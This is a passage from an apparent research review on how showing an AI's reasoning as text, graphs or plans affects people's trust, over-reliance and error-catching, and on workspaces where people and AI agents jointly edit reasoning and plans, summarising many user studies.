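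Difficulty probably matters because a graph takes effort to read. On an easy problem, people can work out the answer themselves, so they have little need for a display. Wang and colleagues found a benefit only when the verbal puzzle was hard enough to justify the effort. The undergraduates in Zhou and colleagues' study benefited even on grade-school problems, but they were checking every step, which is more work than solving the problem.

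Wang and colleagues also compared readers by need for cognition, a person's inclination to engage in effortful thinking. On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-reliance by 19.5 points among people with high scores and had no reliable effect on people with low scores. But across both kinds of puzzle, graphs also made people with higher scores more inclined to reject right answers. The comparison of high and low scorers was exploratory, so it needs further testing before it is used to decide who gets which display.

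All four experiments also used short reasoning. The solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study had at most seven steps, and the problems in Lim and colleagues' study averaged fewer than four. A reader can keep four steps in mind without a diagram. The comprehension results for ReTrace suggest that structure might help more with a trace of several hundred steps, but large graphs can also become impossible to follow. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

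### Choosing a format

Numbered steps with the original problem beside them are the safest choice for a short explanation. Zhou and colleagues' results support this combination over paragraphs, and nothing in Lim and colleagues' results suggests that a plan or template would do better. It is also easy to build, because it doesn't need a program to draw the right arrows.

A graph is worth trying when the answer depends on how several written statements combine, the problem is hard, and the reader has a reason to study it. When the evidence is a picture, marks on the picture itself are more promising than an argument map. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study, including 12 who had received only text, asked for such marks, but the researchers did not test the marks.

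Designers should highlight more than the facts that the model used. They could also mark relevant facts that the answer leaves out, so that the third field goal would stand out as unused. The insurance driver would benefit from seeing "social, domestic and pleasure use" contrasted with their own statement about commuting, which the display would have to get from them.

Before choosing a format, a designer should test the options on errors the system has made and on enough right answers to measure false alarms, keeping the results for right and wrong answers separate. A satisfaction survey can still help to show whether people will use the display.

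## How seeing the reasoning changes trust and reliance

Studies that compare formats for showing an AI's reasoning also need a group that sees only the answer. If that group decides just as well, the reasoning takes extra time to read and may only make people feel more comfortable.

### Results from before reasoning models

Researchers ran such experiments before language models routinely wrote out their reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that studies reporting a benefit from explanations had mostly used AI systems far more accurate than the participants. Explanations in those studies moved people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but people would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

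Bansal and colleagues set tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions like those in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

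For the beer reviews and LSAT questions, these averages combine two opposite effects, because explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on those reviews were so obvious that people learned to distrust it.

Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 300 measured effects, which had a similar result. Neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

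Rationales from language models can also make people more compliant. In an experiment described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators screening real entries to a social impact competition followed a language model's recommendations more often when a written rationale came with them, especially recommendations to reject an entry. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* appears to cover the same experiment. According to Okoone, recommendations alone brought decisions closer to those of four human experts, but adding a rationale did not.

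### Answers, summaries and full traces

In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested the kinds of reasoning text that current products display. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems and an AI chat window, which participants had to use at least once per problem. One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw the answer and a summary of the model's reasoning. The rest saw the full reasoning trace, then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

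The researchers chose problems on which the AI alone scored five out of ten, so nobody could do well by copying it.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Average length of session | 43 min | 59 min | 51 min |

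Summaries of the reasoning raised trust without improving scores. Full traces raised trust by about as much, but people who read them solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both summaries and full traces would raise scores.

Copying the model's answers would have earned five points, so people who saw only the answer must have corrected at least 1.18 of the model's five errors on average. For people who saw full traces, the minimum is 0.46. The true numbers could be higher, since people may also have rejected some right answers. Total scores don't separate accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones, so they don't give a rate of over-reliance.

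People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems, and their confidence in individual answers was also unrealistic. Their average Brier scores were 0.289 with the answer only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three.

The result for full traces has two confounds. GPT-5, used for the other two groups, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. Both models scored five on the chosen problems, but one may have written more confusingly or made more tempting mistakes. The button also changed the order in which people read the material. The length of the text may therefore explain little of the drop in scores.

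The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. But people who saw reasoning also had to answer additional rating questions after every problem, so reading accounts for only part of the extra 16 minutes.

People's comments suggest why seeing the reasoning helped so little. About 35% of those with full traces and 28% of those with summaries described the AI as their main source of answers, while only 21% and 29%, respectively, said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's. People who reported more planning and checking of their own thinking also overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.18).

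Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used the same model throughout. Their 125 participants, all high school graduates, judged DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve the problems, and half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
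|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people with full traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement, though not in catching errors. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces are persuasive but not informative, increasing acceptance whether or not the answer was right. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of 14 points could be chance.

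A smaller experiment is more favourable to explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a language model's explanations, and their accuracy was 29% higher with the explanations. But accuracy can rise just because people follow the model more often, so the result doesn't show that the volunteers became better at spotting mistakes.

### Knowledge that only the person has

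The insurance driver knows about the commute, but the agent doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use knowledge an AI system lacks after reading its reasoning. They asked 752 people to decide whether to hire candidates. The right decision depended on ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and personality fit counted most.

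The AI never had the rating for personality fit. Participants didn't have it for the first 20 candidates either. They saw it for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. For every candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
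| Agreement with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone benefited from the extra rating, but people who saw the AI's reasoning benefited less. Part of this gap arose because they did better in the first half, when agreeing with the AI made sense because participants had no information that it lacked. Their higher agreement in the second half is harder to defend, because they knew that the AI was missing the most important fact and that nothing in its reasoning could make up for it.

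The driver could make the same mistake without misreading anything. Several accurate paragraphs about prices and courtesy cars might make the agent seem thorough, and the driver might then think it had probably taken care of the commute too.

### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

If people read reasoning critically, they should accept fewer answers when the reasoning is bad. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check simple factual claims with a language model's help. Each person saw three sound rationales and three with a planted flaw. Each rationale ended with a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt, or neither.

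People accepted the AI's answer 94% of the time with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one, a significant difference, so they responded to the quality of the reasoning. But this doesn't necessarily improve oversight, because a flawed rationale can lead people to reject a correct answer. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed rationale places the city in California.

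The model's closing statement mattered at least as much. People accepted 96% of answers when the model wrote that it was confident, 91% when it added nothing and 84% when it expressed doubt. The researchers had paired each statement equally often with sound and flawed rationales, so the statements gave no information about whether a rationale was sound.

It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked to see it. With fewer than 25 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. No group saw an answer without a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the rationale helped.

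People may also judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), agreement with the model's answer was the strongest influence on reported trust, even when the reasoning contained errors.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that arguments in favour of an answer made implausible wrong answers seem more plausible, but made very plausible right answers seem less so. Perhaps people wonder why an obvious answer needs an argument.

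### Mistaking ease of reading for understanding

A common explanation for these results is that readers take the ease of following fluent text as evidence that they understand the problem or that the answer is right.

Fernandes and colleagues found some support for this. People who rated the interaction as more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, and these ratings accounted for part of the difference between groups. Trust explained little more once the researchers accounted for the ratings. This evidence is indirect, though, because interest and excitement are not the same as ease, and the groups reported similar workloads.

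After participants judged each of the AI's answers, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When people found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and their judgements were more accurate (67% compared with 56%). Finding a trace helpful was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. However, people rated the trace after deciding, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

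The effect of explanation length is unclear. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people overestimate a language model's accuracy more. In the hiring experiment, extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may also accept wrong answers because checking them takes effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as partly a strategic choice that depends on costs and benefits. A simple version of the idea is that a person checks an answer when

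$$c < p \times d \times L$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer.

Suppose the driver thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the recommended policy is unsuitable. A check would reveal the problem four times in five, and a mistake would cost £300. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £300 = £12. If the driver values an hour at £20, the check is worth up to 36 minutes.

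Reasoning text can change both sides of this inequality. It can lower *c* by showing the driver where to look. But if the driver also concludes from it that the chance of a mistake is only 1 in 200, the check is worth just £1.20, or less than four minutes of the driver's time. The driver may then check less, even though checking has become easier.

Vasconcelos et al. report several results that fit their account. When a task was harder to do alone or with only the AI's prediction, people used explanations more and relied less on the AI's wrong answers. They used explanations less, and over-relied more, when the explanations were harder to understand. Paying people more for correct decisions reduced over-reliance. People also gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

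Fernandes and colleagues present their result for full traces as evidence against this account, which they take to predict that effortful explanations reduce over-reliance. But Vasconcelos et al. found the opposite when they made explanations harder to understand. The account would therefore predict that people skim long traces and then accept them.

### When an explanation allows checking at all

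An explanation that takes little effort to use doesn't help if it gives the reader nothing to check. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform either alone. According to Lim and colleagues, its central claim is that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

In an example from Bansal and colleagues, an AI judged a book review to be positive and highlighted its most positive sentence. The judgement was wrong because the review ended negatively. Reading the highlight confirmed that the review contained a positive sentence, but didn't test the AI's judgement of the whole review. To do that, a person had to read the rest, which the AI was supposed to save them from doing.

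If the insurance agent shows "Cover: social, domestic and pleasure use; commuting excluded" and links to that line of the policy, a driver who commutes can see in seconds that the policy is unsuitable. The driver can't test a general claim such as "this policy offers the best value for your needs".

The argument also explains why results differ so much between tasks. A reader can use the clues in a logic puzzle to test each step, while Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't verify.

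### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

If people accept AI answers because they haven't thought about the problem, a designer can make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with interfaces they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

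Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people either give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to request it. Their results didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them. It covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
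| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that people with the forcing designs did about five points worse when it was right. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

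In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning increased agreement even though everyone had first decided alone. Deciding first therefore doesn't make people immune to persuasion. It may weaken the effect, but the experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step.

Fernandes and colleagues had also hoped that people would form a tentative answer before pressing the button, but the interface didn't require one. They now suggest asking people for their own approach or provisional answer while the model is working. This seems more promising than a delay, since people may not use an empty 30 seconds to think, but their experiment didn't test it.

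A related approach is to explain the AI before people start the task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes experiments with 149 German real estate agents and 200 finance and insurance professionals. For each prediction, participants chose whether to make it themselves or delegate it to an AI whose answer they couldn't see. Some first saw charts of how the AI generally weighed different factors. These participants judged their own ability more accurately than the others did, and delegated more often and more effectively.

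The charts helped mainly when the AI's logic differed from the person's own, which reduced overconfidence. They may have helped because they contain no argument for a particular answer. But the experiments tested people's judgment about when to hand work over, which is a different skill from catching a mistake in the result.

### Showing uncertainty and counterarguments

Accurate signals of uncertainty could help people focus on the answers most likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a language model's accuracy better when the wording of its explanations matched its internal confidence. The experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that people also respond to wording that doesn't match, which makes such wording dangerous.

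Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which accurate confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy but did not improve decisions. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence score to uncertain suggestions made no significant difference.

Bansal and colleagues tested a display that also highlighted evidence for the alternative answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. One possible reason is that the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where it was least confident, so people who simply became more suspicious risked rejecting more right answers than wrong ones.

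Showing arguments for and against every answer looked better in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. People accepted 47% of wrong answers when they saw both arguments, compared with 54% when they saw only the answer, and they also accepted more of the right answers. No other display noticeably improved both figures, but the differences are too small for a study of that size to establish. Showing both arguments would also double the reading, even for users with a simple goal such as finding cheap car insurance.

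### Evidence that people can check

Sources let people test an answer without relying on the AI's argument for it. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. A tool that removed contradictions before showing the reasoning would remove that warning.

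*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust in an answer even when they support it poorly. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references, even invented ones, and their trust typically falls once they look the references up and find them inaccurate. The benefit of citations therefore depends on people checking them.

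Design can encourage people to check sources. Xu et al. (2026) added indicators that let people see at a glance whether they could verify parts of an AI-assisted story about climate. People looked at citations and opened sources more often, and they also trusted the system more. The extra checking is a good sign, but it doesn't show that people found more errors. If the indicators also raised trust among people who didn't open the sources, that could offset some of the benefit.

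### What the remedies cost

*To Trust or to Think* found no significant difference in trust between showing the suggestion at once and using the forcing designs (3.91 compared with 3.72 on a five-point scale), or in willingness to use the system frequently (3.78 compared with 3.62, also out of five). People did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). The paper is often summarised as showing that users dislike being made to think, which overstates these ratings.

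The participants who benefited most from the forcing designs were also the most clearly dissatisfied with them. Among participants with a high need for cognition, the designs cut acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%, but these participants trusted and liked them significantly less than the other interfaces. The remaining participants rated both kinds of interface about equally, and their acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant change.

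The added time is a more obvious drawback. A 30-second wait is tolerable once, but over 82 student answers it would add 41 minutes. The researchers propose using forcing designs only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, depending on how uncertain the AI is and who is using it. This approach requires a system that can predict when it might be wrong, and would miss errors the system makes with high confidence.

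Designers can also choose cases by what is at stake, which doesn't depend on the AI's confidence. The insurance agent could ask "What do you use the car for?" before showing its recommendation. This takes a few seconds, and the driver enters what only they know before seeing any persuasive text.

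## Workspaces that a person and an AI system can both edit

A shared workspace, unlike a display, has to carry a person's changes into the agent's later work. For example, when the insurance agent asks what the driver uses the car for, the answer helps only as long as the agent keeps using it. A shared workspace would keep the answer as an entry in a lasting record, such as "use of the car: commuting", rather than as one message among many in a chat. The driver could correct the entry next month, and the agent would read it before requesting any quotes.

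### Where the idea comes from

Hoque and colleagues trace the hope for this kind of partnership to J. C. R. Licklider, who predicted in 1960 that people and computers would soon think together in ways no human brain had alone. One practical problem was deciding when each should act. In a 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step, Eric Horvitz described a program that read email and could offer to schedule a meeting. The program weighed the benefit of acting against the disruption to someone who didn't want a meeting, and it could ask the user when the right choice was unclear.

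People who share a document also need to know what the others are doing in it. Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg, who studied group software, defined workspace awareness as an up-to-date understanding of who is working in the shared space, what they are working on and what they have changed. Maintaining that understanding is harder with an AI agent, because it can rewrite ten steps of a plan in a few seconds.

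In 2019 Jeffrey Heer argued for shared representations, in which the person and the software express possible actions in the same form. In a data-cleaning tool, for example, the software might suggest ways to reformat a column, and the user could accept one, edit it or write another. Recent tools apply the idea to a language model's reasoning, an agent's plan and the record of a whole conversation.

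### Editing the reasoning before the answer

*Interactive Reasoning* (2025), by Pang, Feng, Heer and colleagues, presents Hippo, a prototype that lets people edit a model's reasoning before they see its answer.

Suppose a user asks Hippo where to travel over spring break. DeepSeek R1 writes its reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o, sorts the text into topics and subtopics. These appear one at a time in a growing tree, with "beach destinations" above Cancun, Miami and some quieter beaches. GPT-4o also flags passages where the user's input would help. If R1 has written that it should include budget-friendly options, Hippo stops and asks about the budget, and the user can answer or skip.

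An early version of Hippo stopped at every node, which demanded too much of the user's attention. The current version stops only at flagged nodes and drops questions that nearly repeat an earlier one. At any point the user can rewrite a node, delete it and everything below it, or add a new branch. Hippo then puts the edited text where R1's reasoning would normally go, and R1 writes its answer from that text.

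When the user hovers over a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the nodes that match it. GPT-4o finds these matches by comparing meanings, so a highlight doesn't show that a node caused the sentence.

The flags could also help the insurance driver, but only if GPT-4o recognised the type of use as something to ask about.

### Agreeing on a plan and dividing the work

A plan is often easier to correct than reasoning, because each step names something the agent will do. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a request is unclear, the system first asks a question. It then drafts a plan, giving each step a title, details and an assigned software agent. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the system revises the plan until the user accepts it.

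In one example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and the plan is to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. The request was clear, so a clarifying question would not have revealed that knowledge.

Once work starts, the user can pause it, take over the browser and hand it back. If the plan stops working, the system drafts a new one for the user to approve. It can also save a finished task as a plan for similar tasks. Reusing a plan saves effort, but any wrong assumption in it can affect every task that uses it.

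Mozannar and colleagues write their plans in ordinary sentences, which are easier to understand than a computer program but less flexible. They expect joint planning to resolve ambiguity, draw on the user's knowledge and planning skills, and let people monitor the agent less closely while it works. Less monitoring is safe only if people examine the plan carefully before they accept it.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) put the AI agent's plan inside a document because the researchers they interviewed already kept their notes, questions and to-do lists in documents. A researcher highlights a question, the agent proposes several plans, and the researcher picks one, which becomes an editable list of steps. A switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or the researcher. For example, the researcher might have the agent search for papers but choose the most important ones themselves.

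If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them. For example, a step that searches for papers similar to a given set no longer makes sense if the step before it now produces a list of authors. The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and Cocoa pauses at any step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can also edit outputs, such as by deleting irrelevant papers, and rerun the later steps from the corrected list.

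### Linked cards for a whole conversation

Hippo covers the reasoning for one answer, but assumptions often outlive the answer in which they first appear. Conklin and North therefore propose a "Knowledge Card" for each exchange in a conversation:

$$K_i = (T_i, R_i, G_i, H_i, P_i)$$

Here *T* is the user's message and the model's response, *R* is any available reasoning text, *G* is a graph made from that text, *H* holds the user's comments and edits, and *P* records where everything came from. The cards are in chronological order, with further links where one exchange reuses a claim from another.

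When a user changes something, the workspace starts a branch, a new continuation of the conversation from that point, and keeps the original available for comparison. If the user rewrites an answer, the workspace labels the new version as written by a person. The label helps keep the person's contributions distinguishable from the AI system's, an aim that Hoque and colleagues call provenance.

Another proposed feature, the Assumption Ledger, lists claims that later exchanges reuse and lets the user endorse, dispute or query each one. It separates the user's commitments from the model's assumptions. The driver would have been more likely to notice the mistake in a ledger entry reading "type of use: social, domestic and pleasure (assumed)" than in a sentence in the middle of a trace.

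### What an edit changes

Suppose the driver opens the agent's first answer and types "commuting" over "social, domestic and pleasure". The words on the screen change, but the model hasn't read them. A language model works from its context, the material it receives with each request, such as instructions, earlier messages and search results. For the edit to have any effect, the software has to assemble a new context and run the model again. Conklin and North write this as

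$$C' = \text{Assemble}(C, \Delta, \text{capabilities})$$

where *C* is the old context, Δ is the edit and "capabilities" are what the model's provider allows. Providers differ considerably. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, requires the software to send back its earlier messages complete with their reasoning. DeepSeek's service ignores earlier reasoning unless the request gives the model tools to use. OpenAI can return reasoning in encrypted form, which the software can pass back but can't read.

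Nobody can remove a single sentence from encrypted reasoning, so if a user wants to exclude something that may be in it, Conklin and North propose restarting from material the workspace can control. Otherwise, the software would tell users it had removed something that may still be influencing the model.

Comments have even less certain effects. They are added to the next request as labelled feedback, but they don't train the model, and the model may not follow them. An edit also can't undo an action, so correcting the context won't cancel the policy if the agent has already bought it.

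### One wrong assumption in three later answers

Suppose the agent assumes "social, domestic and pleasure" use at the start of a conversation and collects quotes on that basis. The driver then asks three questions:

1. Which policy with a courtesy car is cheapest? The agent names one at £540.
2. What would it cost to pay monthly? Instalments add 10%, so the agent says £594 in total.
3. Is it worth renewing the current policy instead? The current insurer wants £600, so the agent says that switching saves £60.

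The driver now notices the assumption, deletes it and asks which policy to buy. The context still contains the old quotes and all three answers. None of the answers mentions the type of use, so searching them for the deleted phrase would find nothing. The model reads that the £540 policy is the cheapest and that switching saves £60, and it will probably recommend the same policy again. Deleting the line also leaves the type of use unspecified, so the model may make the same guess again.

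Suppose the cheapest suitable quote with commuting is £630:

| Item in the context | After deleting the assumption | After a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Type of use | Blank | Commuting |
| Stored quotes | Exclude commuting | Include commuting |
| Cheapest policy | £540 | £630 |
| Total if paid monthly | £594 | £693 |
| Renew or switch | Switching saves £60 | Renewing saves £30 |

The correction reverses the advice in the last row. To update that advice, the software has to record the right type of use, request new quotes, and remove or regenerate all three answers. It should also keep details that were never in doubt, such as the requirement for a courtesy car.

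The simplest method is to discard everything that came after the mistake, but this also loses any sound work and any new requirements the driver mentioned. Conklin and North would instead show the user what the new context keeps and mark the answers that seem to depend on the deleted claim. A program has to infer those dependencies and can miss some. If it has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it will find all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

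It would be better to catch the assumption before anything depends on it. Conklin and North suggest ranking the items to check by

$$S(v) = U(v) \times D(v)$$

where *U* is how uncertain an item is and *D* is the weight of the conclusions that depend on it. Suppose the type of use has an uncertainty of 0.3 and three answers depend on it, while a guess about the driver's preferred excess has an uncertainty of 0.6 and affects one answer. The scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so the workspace would direct the driver to the type of use first.

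The formula's weakness is *U*, the measure of uncertainty. If the model supplies *U* and treats the type of use as settled, *U* might be only 0.05. The score would then fall to 0.15, and the most damaging assumption would rank below the excess. Conklin and North present the formula as a hypothesis to test, and they want serious contradictions and any assumptions the user has marked to stay visible whatever their score.

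### People like the controls but use them sparingly

Pang and colleagues had 16 people use Hippo for one personal dilemma and ordinary editable reasoning text for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. Participants rated both systems from 1 to 7:

| | Editable text | Hippo | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
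| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Barely (p = 0.049) |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |

Both systems allowed editing, so that can't explain the gain in control, which probably came from the tree and the questions. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". Only four people typed their own experiences or opinions into it. Even with Hippo, people rarely made changes unprompted, although all of them answered its questions.

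The dilemmas have no right answers, so the study can't show whether people caught more mistakes. Participants also rated their own awareness of assumptions, and nobody checked whether they could name them. Seven participants felt more cautious about the final answer with Hippo, and seven felt less cautious. One of those who felt less cautious trusted the answer to reflect their feedback, which is risky because the model may not follow it.

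The evidence on shared plans is similar. Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers use both Cocoa and a chat window with the same agent. The participants found Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but their ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly between the two. They edited about a third of the steps in the agent's proposed plans.

When using Cocoa, the researchers spent 34% of the session only inspecting output, compared with 54% when using the chat. They also spent more of the session editing the output. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active involvement. The study did not measure errors, so it could also mean that people checked less.

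Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most had handed nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading and decisions about the main idea. Several also wanted to see what material each step drew on. The agent was using other plans in the same document, but one researcher couldn't tell whether it was. This gap in workspace awareness makes a reused assumption harder to correct, because users can't fix an entry they don't know the agent is reading.

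*Waypoint* (2026) tests a plan for coding agents that people can comment on and that keeps its earlier versions. Participants found it easier to give feedback on particular parts than in the comparison condition (4.71 compared with 3.25), and 15 of 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own (3.88 compared with 3.38), but this is only an improvement if the plans were sound, which the ratings don't measure. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of 24 people using a spreadsheet agent, reports that planning together improved how people perceived the collaboration. Its findings informed the plan mode in Microsoft Excel.

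People may also give a plan little attention if the finished work is beside it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 12 people received an AI writing assistant's plan together with its draft. Four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. Requiring people to accept a plan before the work starts, as Magentic-UI does, at least shows them the plan while it is still easy to change.

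### Whether editing improves the result

The most informative test so far comes from He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They had 248 people supervise an agent based on GPT-3.5 through six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started. Some could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan. Others could do both or neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct:

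| | Neither | Edit the plan | Supervise the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (faulty plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, badly carried out) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped when the plan was faulty but did harm when it was good, and on average it slightly lowered the quality of the plans. Supervising the actions helped with the trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The overall differences between the four groups were not significant.

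In the currency task, few people found the fault. The plan put both trades into one step, but the software could turn each main step into only one action, so the agent never made the second trade. Without editing, the plan failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it said they trusted it to work. Only about one in eight of those who could edit it got the right result.

Part of this is due to the experiment's rigid format. Participants had learned the rule about one action per step in a tutorial, but a person who forgot it would see nothing wrong with the plan. The rule may also explain some of the damage to good plans, because a sensible edit could break it. Current agents are also far more capable than GPT-3.5. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's products, but the experiment shows that being able to edit a plan doesn't ensure that people will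 judge it well.

People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plan. He and colleagues found no improvement in whether people trusted the right plans, which could have justified the lower confidence.

Once the agent had started, participants could no longer change the plan, so those who noticed the missing trade could not add it. Cocoa lets people revise the plan after seeing some results. He and colleagues also suggest showing, beside each step of the plan, the action that the agent expects to take. In the currency task, a single action beside a step with two trades would have made the fault much easier to see.

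*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Hadjigeorgiou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit when people correct a graph of a model's reasoning. They can flag a step, delete it along with everything that follows from it, or add a step of their own. The model then continues from the remaining valid steps. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on grade-school maths, from 79.5% to 94.1% on questions that need several steps of general knowledge, and from 68% to 92%, the widely quoted gain of 24 percentage points, on planning problems that the researchers wrote themselves.

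The people making the corrections were among 24 participants at a university, all with backgrounds in computing or related fields. They could add facts from their own knowledge, while people in the comparison group could only accept the model's answer or ask for a new one. The paper does not state whether participants knew the correct answers. Even if they didn't, many could probably have solved the maths problems unaided, and no group worked without the model. In the paper's worked example, the right answer came as much from the user's judgement as from the graph, because the user prunes a step in which the model adds a farmer's two legs to the total number of legs on a farm.

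The experiment used Llama-2-70B, which is several generations old and made mistakes that current models rarely make. The paper doesn't report how many problems each person corrected. The experiment shows that a competent person with editing tools can repair a weak model's reasoning, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the graph, the editing or the person's own ability to solve the problem.

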